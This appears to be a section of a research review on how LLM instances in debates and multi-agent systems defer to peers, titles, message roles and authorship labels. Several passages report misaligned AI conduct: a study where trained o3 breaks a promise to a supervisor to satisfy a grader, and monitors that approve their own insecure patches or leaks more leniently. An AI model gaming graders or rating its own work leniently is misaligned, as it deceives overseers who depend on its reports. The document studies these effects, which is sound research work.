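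An instance that gives in may also keep some of the information behind its original answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) used questions that require an intermediate fact, such as the country in a question about the capital of someone's homeland. In all four models tested, the internal signals of instances that gave in to a unanimous majority still represented the intermediate fact behind their original answer. Strengthening that signal restored the original answer in two Qwen models but not in Gemma. Instances that agree at the end of a debate may therefore still hold information that could have helped the group.

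### Debating or revising alone

Wynn and colleagues' comparison does not show whether instances changed their answers because of their peers or because they had to answer again. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) separated these two causes in *The Cost of Consensus* by running teams of ten identical instances for three rounds under three conditions. In the debate condition, each instance saw the other nine instances' answers and reasoning. In the self-correction condition, it saw only its own previous answer. In the third condition, it saw other instances' reasoning about unrelated problems, which lengthened the prompt without adding relevant arguments.

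The tests were GSM-Hard, which puts large, unusual numbers into school math problems, and MMLU-Hard, a selection of difficult MMLU subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

| Test and model | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
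| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

Self-correction beat debate in all six rows, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. A single Qwen instance given one attempt scored 25.6% on GSM-Hard. Compared only with this baseline, debate would have appeared to more than double accuracy, but the same gain was available without any discussion.

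Small technical choices can exaggerate the damage from debate. In an earlier run on MMLU-Hard, a limit of 350 tokens cut off so many of Ministral's answers that 82% were unreadable by the last round of debate. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens reduced self-correction's lead over debate from 26.3 points to 3.3.

Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute much of the failure to conformity, reporting "modal sycophancy" rates of up to 85.5%. This measure appears to count every instance whose answer matches its peers' majority, including those that had already chosen that answer. It therefore measures how uniform the team's answers became rather than how often an instance switched to match its peers.

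They also blame voting for some of Qwen's losses, because its instances corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they abandoned correct ones (18.9% against 12.9% on MMLU-Hard). But Qwen started with more correct answers than wrong ones. At about 60% accuracy, the exchange would fix 0.4 × 18.9 = 7.6 answers per hundred and spoil 0.6 × 12.9 = 7.7, so it would have brought no gain whatever the voting rule.

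Smaller tests on two other models gave mixed results. With Qwen2.5-32B, self-correction again beat debate on GSM-Hard, by 63.0% to 58.6%. With Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, debate beat self-correction on MMLU-Hard, by 90.0% to 87.0%, but scored slightly lower on GSM-Hard. The reasoning model changed its answers in only 2–6% of cases, much less often than the others did. The comparison used 100 questions per test, so a three-point lead is weak evidence for debate.

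Two other studies used instances working alone as a control. Hao and colleagues selected MMLU-Pro questions on which five GPT-4o instances disagreed. In 37% of cases, an instance changed its answer without seeing anything from its peers. Of the answers that had stayed stable, 29.3% changed to a peer's answer once the instance saw what the others had chosen. Sharing full reasoning made individual instances more accurate, but the group's vote was no more accurate than with self-reflection, and the exchange used 57% more tokens. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) found small accuracy gains over a vote on the initial answers. However, debate produced unanimous wrong answers more often than separate reflection did, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points, which matters to anyone who treats unanimity as a sign that an answer is safe to accept.

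### Firm opinions and fragile answers

Qian's committee members rarely changed their opinions, while the instances in the other studies often gave up correct answers. These results are compatible because the experiments put very different pressure on the models. Qian's members usually faced one opponent, or two at most, and many agreed from the start. Hao and colleagues chose questions on which the group already disagreed, and each of Bertalanič and Fortuna's instances faced nine peers.

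The instructions also differed. Wynn and colleagues asked each instance to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice" and give an updated answer, which suggests an update is expected. Qian told the instances that their position could stay the same. Qian also used 2026 models that reason before they answer, while most of the factual tests used older or much smaller models. Qwen3-8B's firmness suggests that reasoning may matter more than whether the question is about a fact or an opinion. To find out, researchers would have to give the same models both kinds of question under the same prompts.

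A low rate of change isn't reassuring in itself, either. If a model is right 90% of the time, changing 5% of its answers could cut its errors by half or increase them by half.

### Where debate helps

The best case for debate comes from logic puzzles. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) tested teams of models such as GPT-5-nano, Qwen-Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on puzzles where each character is a knight, who always tells the truth; a knave, who always lies; or a spy, who can do either. The teams had to work out each character's role from the characters' statements. The instances proposed full solutions, then discussed one character at a time and reconsidered that character's role before moving on.

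The share of puzzles that the group solved completely rose from 17.3% to 69.3% with four characters and from 3.3% to 36.0% with eight. The starting figures are unusually low because the group voted on each character separately, which can combine parts of different solutions into one that no instance proposed. But the individual instances also improved, from 35.3% to 77.1% on the four-character puzzles.

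These figures compare answers before and after the debate, so they include the benefit of going through the puzzle again one character at a time. An instance working through the same steps alone might also have improved a good deal. Still, arguments should help on logic puzzles, because anyone can check a proposed role against the characters' statements. Everyday knowledge questions can't be checked this way, which may be why debate never helped on CommonsenseQA in Wynn and colleagues' tests but sometimes helped on school mathematics.

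Even here, majorities were hard to overturn. Instances that began in a wrong majority corrected themselves 34.4% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30.0% with GPT-5-mini, but only 3.6% with Flash-Lite. These rare reversals contributed most to the final accuracy. Groups also did better when their first answers had no clear majority, by about 8.5 percentage points after allowing for other factors. The instances in those groups had reached different conclusions on their own, whereas a devil's advocate only imitates disagreement.

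Qian suggests that designers should give instances different information, environments or tools, and rely less on assigned attitudes. One of the rare changes of opinion partly illustrates this. Asked about the morality of homosexuality, GPT-5.6 Terra had answered "not a moral issue", reasoning that an orientation can't be right or wrong. It switched to "morally acceptable" after Inkling pointed out that a survey asking this would normally mean people and their relationships. Inkling had the same information as Terra, so the example shows the value of a new consideration more than of new facts.

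Kenton and colleagues (2024), whom Qian cites, provide stronger support. They found that debate helped a judge when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't, while results on other tasks were mixed. The imaginary software vulnerability that fooled every reviewer until one instance ran a test also fits this pattern. But Qian did not test the suggestion, and when information is divided, an instance may fail to pass on a fact that another needs. An experiment could use the same models and total evidence to compare a team that divides the evidence with one that shares all of it and has a devil's advocate.

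## Deference to agents with authoritative titles

Instances in a debate often change their answers even when none of them has a title. Calling one of them "Supervisor" or "Expert" gives the others another reason to defer to it, which does harm if they accept an argument they would have rejected from another instance.

Deference to titles is related to sycophancy, which *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) describes as a model matching its answer to what a user believes, even when the belief is false. With deference to a title, the pressure comes from the status of whoever holds the view, who may be another model instance. A good argument should change an answer whoever makes it, so an experiment on deference has to keep the words the same and change only the title. In ordinary conversation, the effects of status and argument are hard to separate. According to *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities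 that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), an agent that makes a group's final decision is influenced by its peers' apparent expertise and by the length and style of their arguments.

### Nine titles and the general public

Choi and colleagues had two instances of a model discuss which of two texts was better. One was always called "General Public". The other had one of nine titles, which they sorted into three kinds using a 1959 theory of social power:

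- legitimate power, from a formal position: Judge, Foreman, Management
- referent power, from personal respect: Supervisor, Leader, Mentor
- expert power, from knowledge: Specialist, Expert, Attorney

The General Public agent spoke first, and the two agents then alternated for 12 turns. At set points, the researchers asked an agent to score both texts out of ten, without adding the scores to the conversation. The text with the higher score counted as the agent's choice, and equal scores counted as neutral. The researchers recorded the titled agent's choice at turn 2, after its first message, and measured how often the General Public agent's choice matched it at turns 1, 4, 8 and 12. The titled agent had not yet spoken at turn 1, so any later rise in matches means that the General Public agent had moved towards the titled agent's first opinion. Choi and colleagues wanted texts with no officially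 better option, because two agents can also come to agree by both finding the right answer.

The researchers tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 on 80 pairs of texts from the FairEval dataset and 60 from Topical-Chat. With GPT-4o on FairEval, agreement with the Supervisor rose from 66.3% at turn 1 to 76.3% at turn 4, a gain of eight pairs. Agreement with the Judge fell from 86.3% to 85.0%, or one pair, the only decrease among the 36 combinations of title, model and dataset. Most of the change had happened by turn 4, and eight more turns added little.

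Choi and colleagues conclude that legitimate power has less influence than the other two kinds in both models. The averages that they quote for this don't match their own detailed results, which give the following rises between turns 1 and 4, in percentage points:

| Model and texts | Legitimate | Referent | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, FairEval | 1.6 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4o, Topical-Chat | 10.0 | 18.3 | 14.4 |
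| DeepSeek R1, FairEval | 10.4 | 11.7 | 10.4 |
| DeepSeek R1, Topical-Chat | 10.6 | 9.4 | 8.3 |

The pattern holds for GPT-4o but not for DeepSeek R1. The sorting of roles is also debatable, because a supervisor and a foreman have much the same job, yet one is classed as referent and the other as legitimate.

### The same words under a new title

Agreement may rise in any conversation, whatever the agents are called, and this experiment had no untitled pair for comparison. In a second experiment, Choi and colleagues took conversations between two untitled agents, both named "General Public", renamed the second speaker without changing what either agent said, and collected the scores again. The table shows agreement at turns 1 and 4. For GPT-4o, the titled average leaves out "Management" because the published figures for that title seem to have been swapped between the two sets of texts.

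| Model and texts | Both "General Public" | Second agent titled (average) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, FairEval | 91.3% → 98.8% | 65.5% → 70.6% |
| GPT-4o, Topical-Chat | 71.7% → 75.0% | 52.9% → 63.3% |
| DeepSeek R1, FairEval | 93.8% → 98.8% | 84.2% → 98.2% |
| DeepSeek R1, Topical-Chat | 86.7% → 91.7% | 88.0% → 97.0% |

Agreement also rose in the untitled pairs, so the rises in the first experiment are weak evidence of deference. In three of the four rows, agreement rose more with a title, but usually from a lower starting point. By turn 4, the General Public agent agreed with a titled GPT-4o agent less often than with an untitled one. Only DeepSeek R1 on Topical-Chat ended with clearly more agreement under a title, a difference of about three pairs of texts.

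The title had a larger effect on the agent that held it. The opening message was the same in both conditions, so the lower agreement at turn 1 probably comes from the titled agent's own scores. On FairEval, GPT-4o's choice matched the opening speaker's 91.3% of the time when GPT-4o was named "General Public" and 53.8% when it was named "Judge", although the conversation contained the same words.

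Choi and colleagues therefore argue that the pair drifts towards the titled agent because that agent keeps its position while the General Public agent stays flexible, not because the General Public agent actively submits to authority. This is plausible, but they recorded the titled agent's choice only at turn 2. The scores show that it was less influenced by the opening message, not whether it kept its position for the next ten turns. The name "General Public" also isn't neutral, since it suggests a layperson. A conversation between two Judges would help show how much of the flexibility comes from that name.

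They also found that other agents don't follow an authority who takes no side. In the first experiment, agreement rose from 45.5% to 90.9% when GPT-4o's Supervisor preferred one of the Topical-Chat texts, but fell from 62.5% to 6.3% when it scored them equally. However, the General Public agent often began with a tie as well, and it may have come to prefer one text as the discussion went on. Agreement with a neutral Supervisor would then fall even if the title had no influence. Ties also explain much of the odd result for GPT-4o in the second experiment. Without the cases where the titled agent gave a tie, agreement on FairEval started between 82% and 92% and reached 95% to 100% by turn 4, close to the figures for the untitled pair.

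### Senior experts and junior trainees

*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) provides a cleaner test of which agent defers. Two instances of GPT-4.1-nano rated how positive a film review was on a scale from 0 to 1, saw each other's rating, and could then revise their own. Barkett counted an instance as deferring if it moved its rating towards its partner's. When both had equal status, they deferred in 42.5% and 44.1% of about 500 trials. When one was a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee", the senior deferred in 24.1% and the junior in 59.2%. The difference in status therefore reduced the senior's deference by about as much as it increased the junior's, which supports part of Choi and colleagues' explanation.

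However, besides assigning titles, these prompts told the instances whose judgment should take precedence. In a pilot whose prompts listed only credentials and experience, the gap between the two instances was 6 points, which could have been due to chance, compared with 35 points in the main experiment. Much of the effect may therefore come from a model following an instruction to defer.

Barkett also paired GPT-4.1-nano with the older GPT-3.5-turbo. Making the older model the senior had almost no effect, and both deferred about 75% of the time. Barkett suggests that the models recognise which of them is more capable. That is hard to reconcile with the newer model deferring just as often as the older one when neither had a status. A simpler explanation is that two different models disagree more often than two copies of one model. An instance can only move towards a rating that differs from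 its own, so more disagreement gives both models more chances to defer.

Other studies found that authority added no influence. Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026), in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, had groups of three instances work on logic puzzles. They told one instance in each group, "You are the instructor for this group," and called the others students. The instructor had no extra information and got only 14.5% of the chances to speak, less than half an equal share. Groups whose instructor began with the right answer lost more accuracy during discussion than groups whose instructor began with a wrong one. They also had more accuracy to lose, so the label may not have caused the difference, but it clearly didn't make the group adopt the instructor's answer.

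In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), eight models followed a stated norm 80% to 88% of the time. Compliance did not differ consistently between norms that came from an executive order and norms that a few people mentioned casually. If a model already complies with nearly everything, an authoritative title can't raise its compliance much.

### A physician's wrong hint

Titles have a stronger effect when a model sees only someone's answer and no reasons. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) gave three small open-weight models questions from US medical licensing exams. They followed each question with a hint such as "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B", where B was wrong. Other hints named a chief resident, a third-year student or a first-year student as the source. On questions the models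 had answered correctly without a hint, the physician's hint reduced accuracy to 15% for Llama-3.1-8B, 29% for Qwen3-8B and 34% for Gemma-2-9B. The drop in accuracy was smaller at each lower rank.

Joswin and colleagues then estimated which answer the models favoured at each of their successive processing layers. In Gemma, the hint had no measurable effect until a late layer, where the model abruptly began to favour the physician's answer over the correct one. They also trained a small classifier, called a probe, on runs without a hint to identify the correct option from the model's internal signals. On questions where the physician's hint had changed the model's answer, the probe's accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. They conclude that authority erases the correct answer from the model's internal representation.

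"Erases" is probably too strong. When a model answers correctly, the correct option is also the one it is about to give, so the probe may have learned to detect the upcoming answer rather than the model's knowledge. In one of the paper's examples, Gemma worked out the right laboratory values for a patient with untreated diabetes, both with and without the physician's hint. With the hint, it then chose an option that contradicted those values, so the knowledge was still available but the model didn't use it in its final choice.

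The internal signal for authority may also vary with the question. Adding the signal from a question's hint to a run of that question without the hint reproduced 63% to 82% of the changed answers. Adding the average signal across all questions changed at most 7%, so Joswin and colleagues doubt that a single adjustment could remove the bias.

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) told eight models that a wrong trivia answer came from "the verified source". All except Gemini 3.1 Pro abandoned 45% to 88% of their correct answers, including GPT-5.4. In most of the models, the same wrong answer had less effect when it came from a user who claimed to be a domain expert. Kumar and Chopra also found an adjustment that works across questions, which is to remove the model's internal signal for an endorsement. They identified one signal for the source's endorsement and another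 for the user's. In Qwen3.5-27B, removing the source signal cut agreement with a wrong source by 69.6 points and agreement with a wrong user by 16.8. Removing the user signal cut agreement with a wrong source by 10.8 points and agreement with a wrong user by 41.6. If this holds more widely, training a model not to flatter its users may leave it almost as willing to believe an agent or document that seems authoritative.

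### Experts, friends and other models

A model in a multi-agent system may have to choose between a person's advice and another model's. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions, each with an answer said to be the unanimous choice of one to nine friends, domain experts or other language models. The researchers chose that answer at random, so it was right half the time regardless of the source named.

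Without advice, the models answered about 11% of reading-comprehension questions incorrectly. They repeated a wrong answer in 16.0% of cases when nine other language models all gave it, and in 36.5% when nine experts did. Friends had about as much influence as other models. In a second test, one person and one language model gave the tested models conflicting advice. The tested models rarely changed their original answers. When they did, they moved towards a human expert 81% to 95% of the time, depending on the type of question. If the person was a friend, they moved towards the other language model more often.

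The effect therefore came from the label "expert" rather than "human". The study never labeled another model an expert, so it can't show how much extra trust a model instance would get from that title.

Following experts can also be reasonable. Suppose that a model is right with probability p on yes-or-no questions, an adviser is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. If they disagree, the odds that the adviser is right are

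q(1 − p) : p(1 − q)

so the model should switch only if q is greater than p. Nine advisers can be worth following even if each is weaker than the model. If each is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, their unanimous answer carries odds of (0.6/0.4)⁹, or about 38 to 1. A model that is right 88% of the time has odds of about 7 to 1 on its own answer, so it should give way. Bajaj and Tiganj's models had no means of knowing that the experts' answers were random.

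By the same reasoning, a titled copy of the model deserves no extra weight. Two instances of one model have equal accuracy, so q equals p and the odds are even, whatever their titles. Deference makes sense if the titled instance has seen documents the other hasn't, has run a test, or runs on a stronger model. The title is then useful only as a sign of that advantage, and it misleads when a developer assigns it to an instance that has none.

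### Written labels and real message roles

Conversational models receive their input as separate messages, each marked with a role. The system message contains the system prompt, user messages contain a person's requests, and tool messages contain results from software. Developers generally expect the system message to have priority. A phrase such as "operator policy" inside a message is only a label that anyone who can write the message can add.

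In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested how 14 open-weight models respond to conflicting instructions. They kept the wording of each instruction fixed and changed its position, its real message role or its written label. Position had a large effect. When two conflicting instructions shared a message, the models usually followed the first. When the instructions came in separate messages, Qwen models often followed the later one.

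The real system role gave less protection than developers might expect. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model was less likely to obey an opening policy when it was in the system message than when it was labelled text in a user message. The system message also contained the tool descriptions, which may have interfered with the policy. In other kinds of task, the system role helped the gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to give system messages priority.

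Laddha and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that phrases such as "CEO requires" influence models more than the system role does. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) similarly describes models that often ignore the priority of the system message but strongly obey social cues such as authority. An executor may therefore obey a "supervisor" because of its title, or because of where its message appears, even if the software gives the supervisor no authority.

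The type of message can also affect how critically a model reads an argument. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, gave Llama-3.1-8B arguments from other models in favor of a wrong answer. Weak arguments convinced it much less often than strong ones when they came in a user message. When the same arguments came as a tool result, it nearly always accepted the wrong answer, even when they were weak. Software that runs several instances often passes one instance's report to another as a tool result, so the second instance may trust a poor critique more than it should.

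### What training contributes

Many researchers blame deference on the training that turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into an assistant. Developers train the model to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly, and people often like to be agreed with. Bajaj and Tiganj suggest that this training also teaches models to go along with other opinions in the prompt.

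Direct comparisons of base and trained models give conflicting results. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), the instruction-trained version of Llama 3 deferred to an authority's wrong claim 76% of the time, and the base version did so 36% of the time. For Llama 3.1, the rates were 85% and 60%. Kumarappan and Mujoo tested base and trained models under pressure from several peers, and the base models gave in at least as often in 10 of 12 comparisons. Both results could be right if training makes models more respectful of authorities but less easily led by a group. Base models are also awkward to test because they may treat a wrong claim as text to continue rather than advice to weigh. Human writing is full of people who believe their doctors and obey their managers, so a model could learn some deference before any assistant training.

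In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a model attempts tasks and an automated grader scores the results. The model may therefore learn to seek the grader's approval instead of doing what the developer wanted. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version further on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

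| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Late in training, the model's behavior depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted, even when the company's leadership wanted the opposite. In coding tests that set other authorities against each other, such as users against the company's leadership, its preferences changed comparatively little over the same period. Training made the model more sensitive to whoever gives the score, but not more deferential to rank in general.

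A model that has learned to please graders might treat an instance with a name like "verifier" or "evaluator" as a grader, and produce work meant to look good to it. Højmark and colleagues didn't test role names, so this is a guess.

### Following a superior at work

In real organisations, a superior's doubt can be a good reason to check something again. Wang (2026), in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, studied this in auditing, where professional standards specify what should change an estimate. Nine models, including GPT-6 and Claude models, each worked for an auditor checking a manufacturer's accounts. In one case, the client had set aside $850,000 for unpaid bills, the audit team expected $1.95 million, and the client's documents justified half of the difference, so the supported figure was $1.4 million.

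After each model gave its estimate, the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague, or the client's chief financial officer objected, without evidence, that it was too high or too low. Under the standards, the client's unsupported opinion should carry no weight. The partner's objection isn't evidence either, but it is a legitimate part of reviewing the work.

No model gave in significantly when the client's officer wanted a lower figure, and only two, both open-weight, did so for the partner. Most changes were towards a more cautious estimate and came at the request of the partner or the colleague. If the partner or the officer also hinted at a promotion or a job, the models gave in less, and most of them reported the matter to someone more senior. Their responses depended on who was asking and what that person stood to gain, not just on rank. Kumar and Chopra's models gave in far more easily,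 but they had only a trivia question and a note, while Wang's had a file of documents to check.

Agents with senior titles can also defer to their juniors. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in senior roles modelled on real institutions. As judges, the models could check the lawyers' statements against the court record, and they repeated a planted false fact in only 2.9% of rulings.

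Choosing papers for a conference was harder. An agent acting as area chair read a paper and its reviews and recommended a decision, and a program chair with the same material made the final decision. Xie and colleagues wrote three vague reviews that argued against the conference's real decision and one specific review that supported it. The program chairs sided with the vague majority in 48% of cases, from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3. Some of these decisions may have been sound, because models that saw only the paper also disagreed with the real decision fairly often. The vague reviews raised the rate of disagreement by about 17 percentage points. When the prompt listed the chairs' duties, including a duty to override recommendations based only on a vote count, the program chairs sided with the vague majority in 28% of cases, but they also agreed less often with well-argued majorities.

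Without the list of duties, the program chair's decision matched the area chair's recommendation in 933 of 944 cases. The program chair may have deferred to the area chair, or the same model may have reached the same conclusion twice from the same material. Either way, adding a more senior role did little to stop errors.

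## Labels of identity and authorship

Developers often ask the instance that produced a piece of work to check it too, with a follow-up message such as "Now review your patch." This takes less computation than starting a second instance, because the model has already processed the conversation. But even if the message gives the model a new role, the work still appears in the model's own earlier turn. Multi-agent systems also use labels to identify who wrote an answer or which company's model an agent runs on. Although these labels describe authorship and identity rather than a job, they can also change how a model judges a piece of work.

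### One action in three places

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether a model judges an action more leniently when the conversation implies that the model took it. They kept the action the same and changed where it appeared:

- Fresh context: a new conversation starts with a user message that contains the action and asks for a rating.
- Later turn: the action stands in the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
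- Same turn: the model produces the action and rates it in a single response.

The ten models included Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. In one coding task, the models wrote patches for SWE-bench, a set of real software problems with tests to check whether a patch works, and rated how correct the patches were. In another, the researchers planted requests for something insecure in code comments. They kept the patches where the model complied, then asked it how risky each one was and whether to approve it. The computer-use settings involved actions such as responding to scam emails and sending confidential documents to outsiders.

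Every model rated its actions as safer or more correct in at least some settings when they appeared in its own turn. In one setting, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve an insecure patch. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak's risk 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context but 0 when the leak was its own action. The opposite reversal was five to ten times rarer.

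If ratings rose equally for working and faulty patches, a developer could correct for this by raising the pass mark. Khullar and colleagues tested this using the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). It fell from 0.99 in a fresh context to 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same turn. This means the model ranked such a pair wrongly about once in 100 times in a fresh context and 11 times in 100 in the same turn. Ratings rose more for faulty patches than for working ones, so the model became worse at telling them apart as well as more lenient.

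The 0.99 is surprisingly high, since it is hard to tell from reading a patch whether it will pass its tests. A commenter on a LessWrong summary of *Self-Attribution Bias* noticed that most of the models seemed to rate GPT-5's patches below those of the much weaker GPT-5-nano. Nearly perfect judges would be unlikely to do that, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its exact size.

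### Authorship stated in words

Khullar and colleagues also varied the stated author of an insecure patch shown in a fresh context. They labeled the patch as the model's own work, labeled it as another model's work, or left the author unstated. A given model's average risk ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. Moving the patch into the model's own turn had a much larger effect, lowering its risk ratings.

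The word "reviewer" is also only a statement in the prompt. The study didn't test whether that title makes a model stricter in a follow-up message, but if "you wrote this" barely changes a rating, "you are a reviewer" probably won't cancel the effect of position. A developer can avoid the problem by copying the work into a new conversation. This takes some extra computation because the model has to read the material again.

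In more subjective tasks, telling a model who made something can also affect how the model rates it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then rate such selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. Every selection used the same prewritten sentences, so a judge couldn't favour its own writing style. All ten judges gave higher scores when the prompt called a selection "your own selection" than when it attributed the selection to "another language model". The averages were about 4.9 and 4.5, regardless of who had made the selection.

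Both this study and the one by Khullar and colleagues found that words have a modest effect. A gap of 0.4 is about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale, and half a point is 5% of a scale from 0 to 10, so the two results disagree less than they first appear to. Only one of the studies compared the effect of words with the effect of position.

Chae and colleagues found little sign that models prefer their own work when it is unlabelled. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above those of other models, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. The judges' average preference for their own selections was 0.003 points after adjusting for quality and each judge's strictness. This average excludes two judges that, for each quality they rated, gave at least 81% of their ratings to two neighbouring scores.

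Changing a document's filename can change the mark an AI model gives it. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to give marks out of ten for the writing in four of his own documents. He changed only the filename, for example from "Document_from_Chen" to "Document_from_Claude". Names of AI models typically moved the average mark by 0.1 to 0.2 points, and the three judges showed no consistent preference for their own brand. The effects were larger on some single documents. Compared with rival models' names, Claude's name raised Sonnet's mark for a sample exam answer by 0.75 points and lowered its mark for a book extract by 0.56. A developer who tested only for average bias could easily miss errors of that size.

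### Why tests on stored examples miss the bias

Developers usually test a monitor on a fixed set of actions by people or other models. Khullar and colleagues imitated such a test by placing other models' patches in a model's own turn, as if it had written them. The bias was then much weaker, and often absent. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in the later-turn format. A developer relying on this result would expect about one ranking error in 100 pairs, but might get eight to eleven when the monitor judged its own work.

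The figures of 0.89 and 0.92 appear to come from GPT-5 rating its own patches, so that comparison changes the judge as well as the author. But Khullar and colleagues also had models rate each other's patches in many combinations, and the bias was usually strongest when a model judged its own. This rules out the explanation that a follow-up question alone raises marks, because other models' patches would then have gained just as much. The model seems to respond to something in text that it actually wrote, though nobody has established what.

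The pattern has exceptions. Models also lowered their risk ratings in 200 computer-use scenarios that the researchers had prepared. When prepared essays on ethical questions appeared to be their own, seven of the ten models became harsher on average, according to the paper's ranking, although its text describes leniency as more common. A test on stored examples can therefore mislead in either direction. To learn how a model will perform when monitoring its own work, a developer has to let it act and then have it rate what it did.

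When Claude Sonnet 4 rated risky code, giving it more tokens to reason with didn't consistently reduce the bias, though it did in some cases. Khullar and colleagues suggest that the bias may have weakened in those cases because the software removes the hidden reasoning before the model rates the action, so the remaining conversation looks less like text the model would have produced.

The tasks were short and did not test how the bias develops over a job in which a model takes hundreds of actions.

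### Reviewing in a fresh session

If position causes leniency, a model should catch more mistakes in a fresh conversation. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and compared ways of having a model find them. Review in a fresh session had an F1 score of 28.6%, and a single review in the original session had 27.1%. That difference could easily be chance. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly lower than the fresh-session review.

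This is weaker support for fresh sessions than the self-attribution study would suggest. But the errors were planted, so the model was looking for mistakes it hadn't made, a situation in which Khullar and colleagues usually found little bias. The F1 scores also don't show whether the second review in the same session missed more errors or raised more false alarms.

A fresh context removes one source of leniency but doesn't guarantee good judgment. A model can also be too harsh on its own work, as Tanveer's self-reviewer was. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) gave Claude and OpenAI's Codex the same instruction to review their own drafts and got opposite outcomes. The paper's most plausible explanation is that the two models do different amounts of checking before they submit a draft. One self-review made a program work by restoring a few missing values, while another broke a working program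 by tidying up a delicate part of it.

### Debate without names

Debate prompts usually label each previous answer as the instance's own or a peer's. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested what happens without those labels. They first measured how often an instance that disagreed with one peer then adopted the peer's answer (conformity) and how often it kept its own (obstinacy).

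In their model of the process, an instance starts with some belief in each answer, a(own) and a(peer). Reading the two answers then adds weights, w(own) and w(peer), that depend on whose answer it is:

conformity − obstinacy = [a(peer) − a(own) + w(peer) − w(own)] ÷ total weight on all answers

If the prompt hides who wrote each answer, the two added weights must be equal and cancel. When both instances are copies of one model, neither has a systematic advantage, so the difference in belief should also average out to zero. Any consistent preference an instance shows for the peer's answer or its own must then come from the labels.

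The standard prompt labelled one answer "your most recent opinion" and the other as another agent's opinion. The anonymous version listed both as agents' opinions, in random order. The table shows conformity minus obstinacy on medical questions, so a positive number means a lean towards the other agent's answer.

| Model | With labels | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.608 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.435 | 0.027 |
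| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.236 | 0.036 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.151 | −0.157 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.082 | −0.067 |

With labels, Qwen2.5-32B adopted its peer's answer in 80% of disagreements and kept its own in 19%. Without them, it chose each about half the time. Labels shifted choices towards the peer's answer in 18 of the 20 combinations of five models and four question sets. Llama's result without labels is a rough guide to the noise in these figures, because a model that can't tell which answer was its own has no obvious way to favour it.

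Models in the self-attribution study favoured their own work, while those tested by Choi, Zhu and Li favoured their peers'. The prompts probably explain much of the difference. The standard debate prompt tells an instance to consider "these agents' opinions" when updating its response, and it describes only the peer's answer this way. The anonymous prompt describes both answers this way. Removing the labels therefore also removed a hint to follow the peer, so some of what Choi, Zhu and Li call sycophancy may just be compliance with the prompt.

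The anonymous version seems to make individual instances steadier. On the medical questions, Qwen2.5-32B abandoned a correct answer for a peer's wrong one 64.3% less often, while it accepted a peer's correct answer only 14.9% less often. Yet group accuracy stayed largely unchanged on all four question sets. Instances may have disagreed too rarely for the improvement to affect many final votes.

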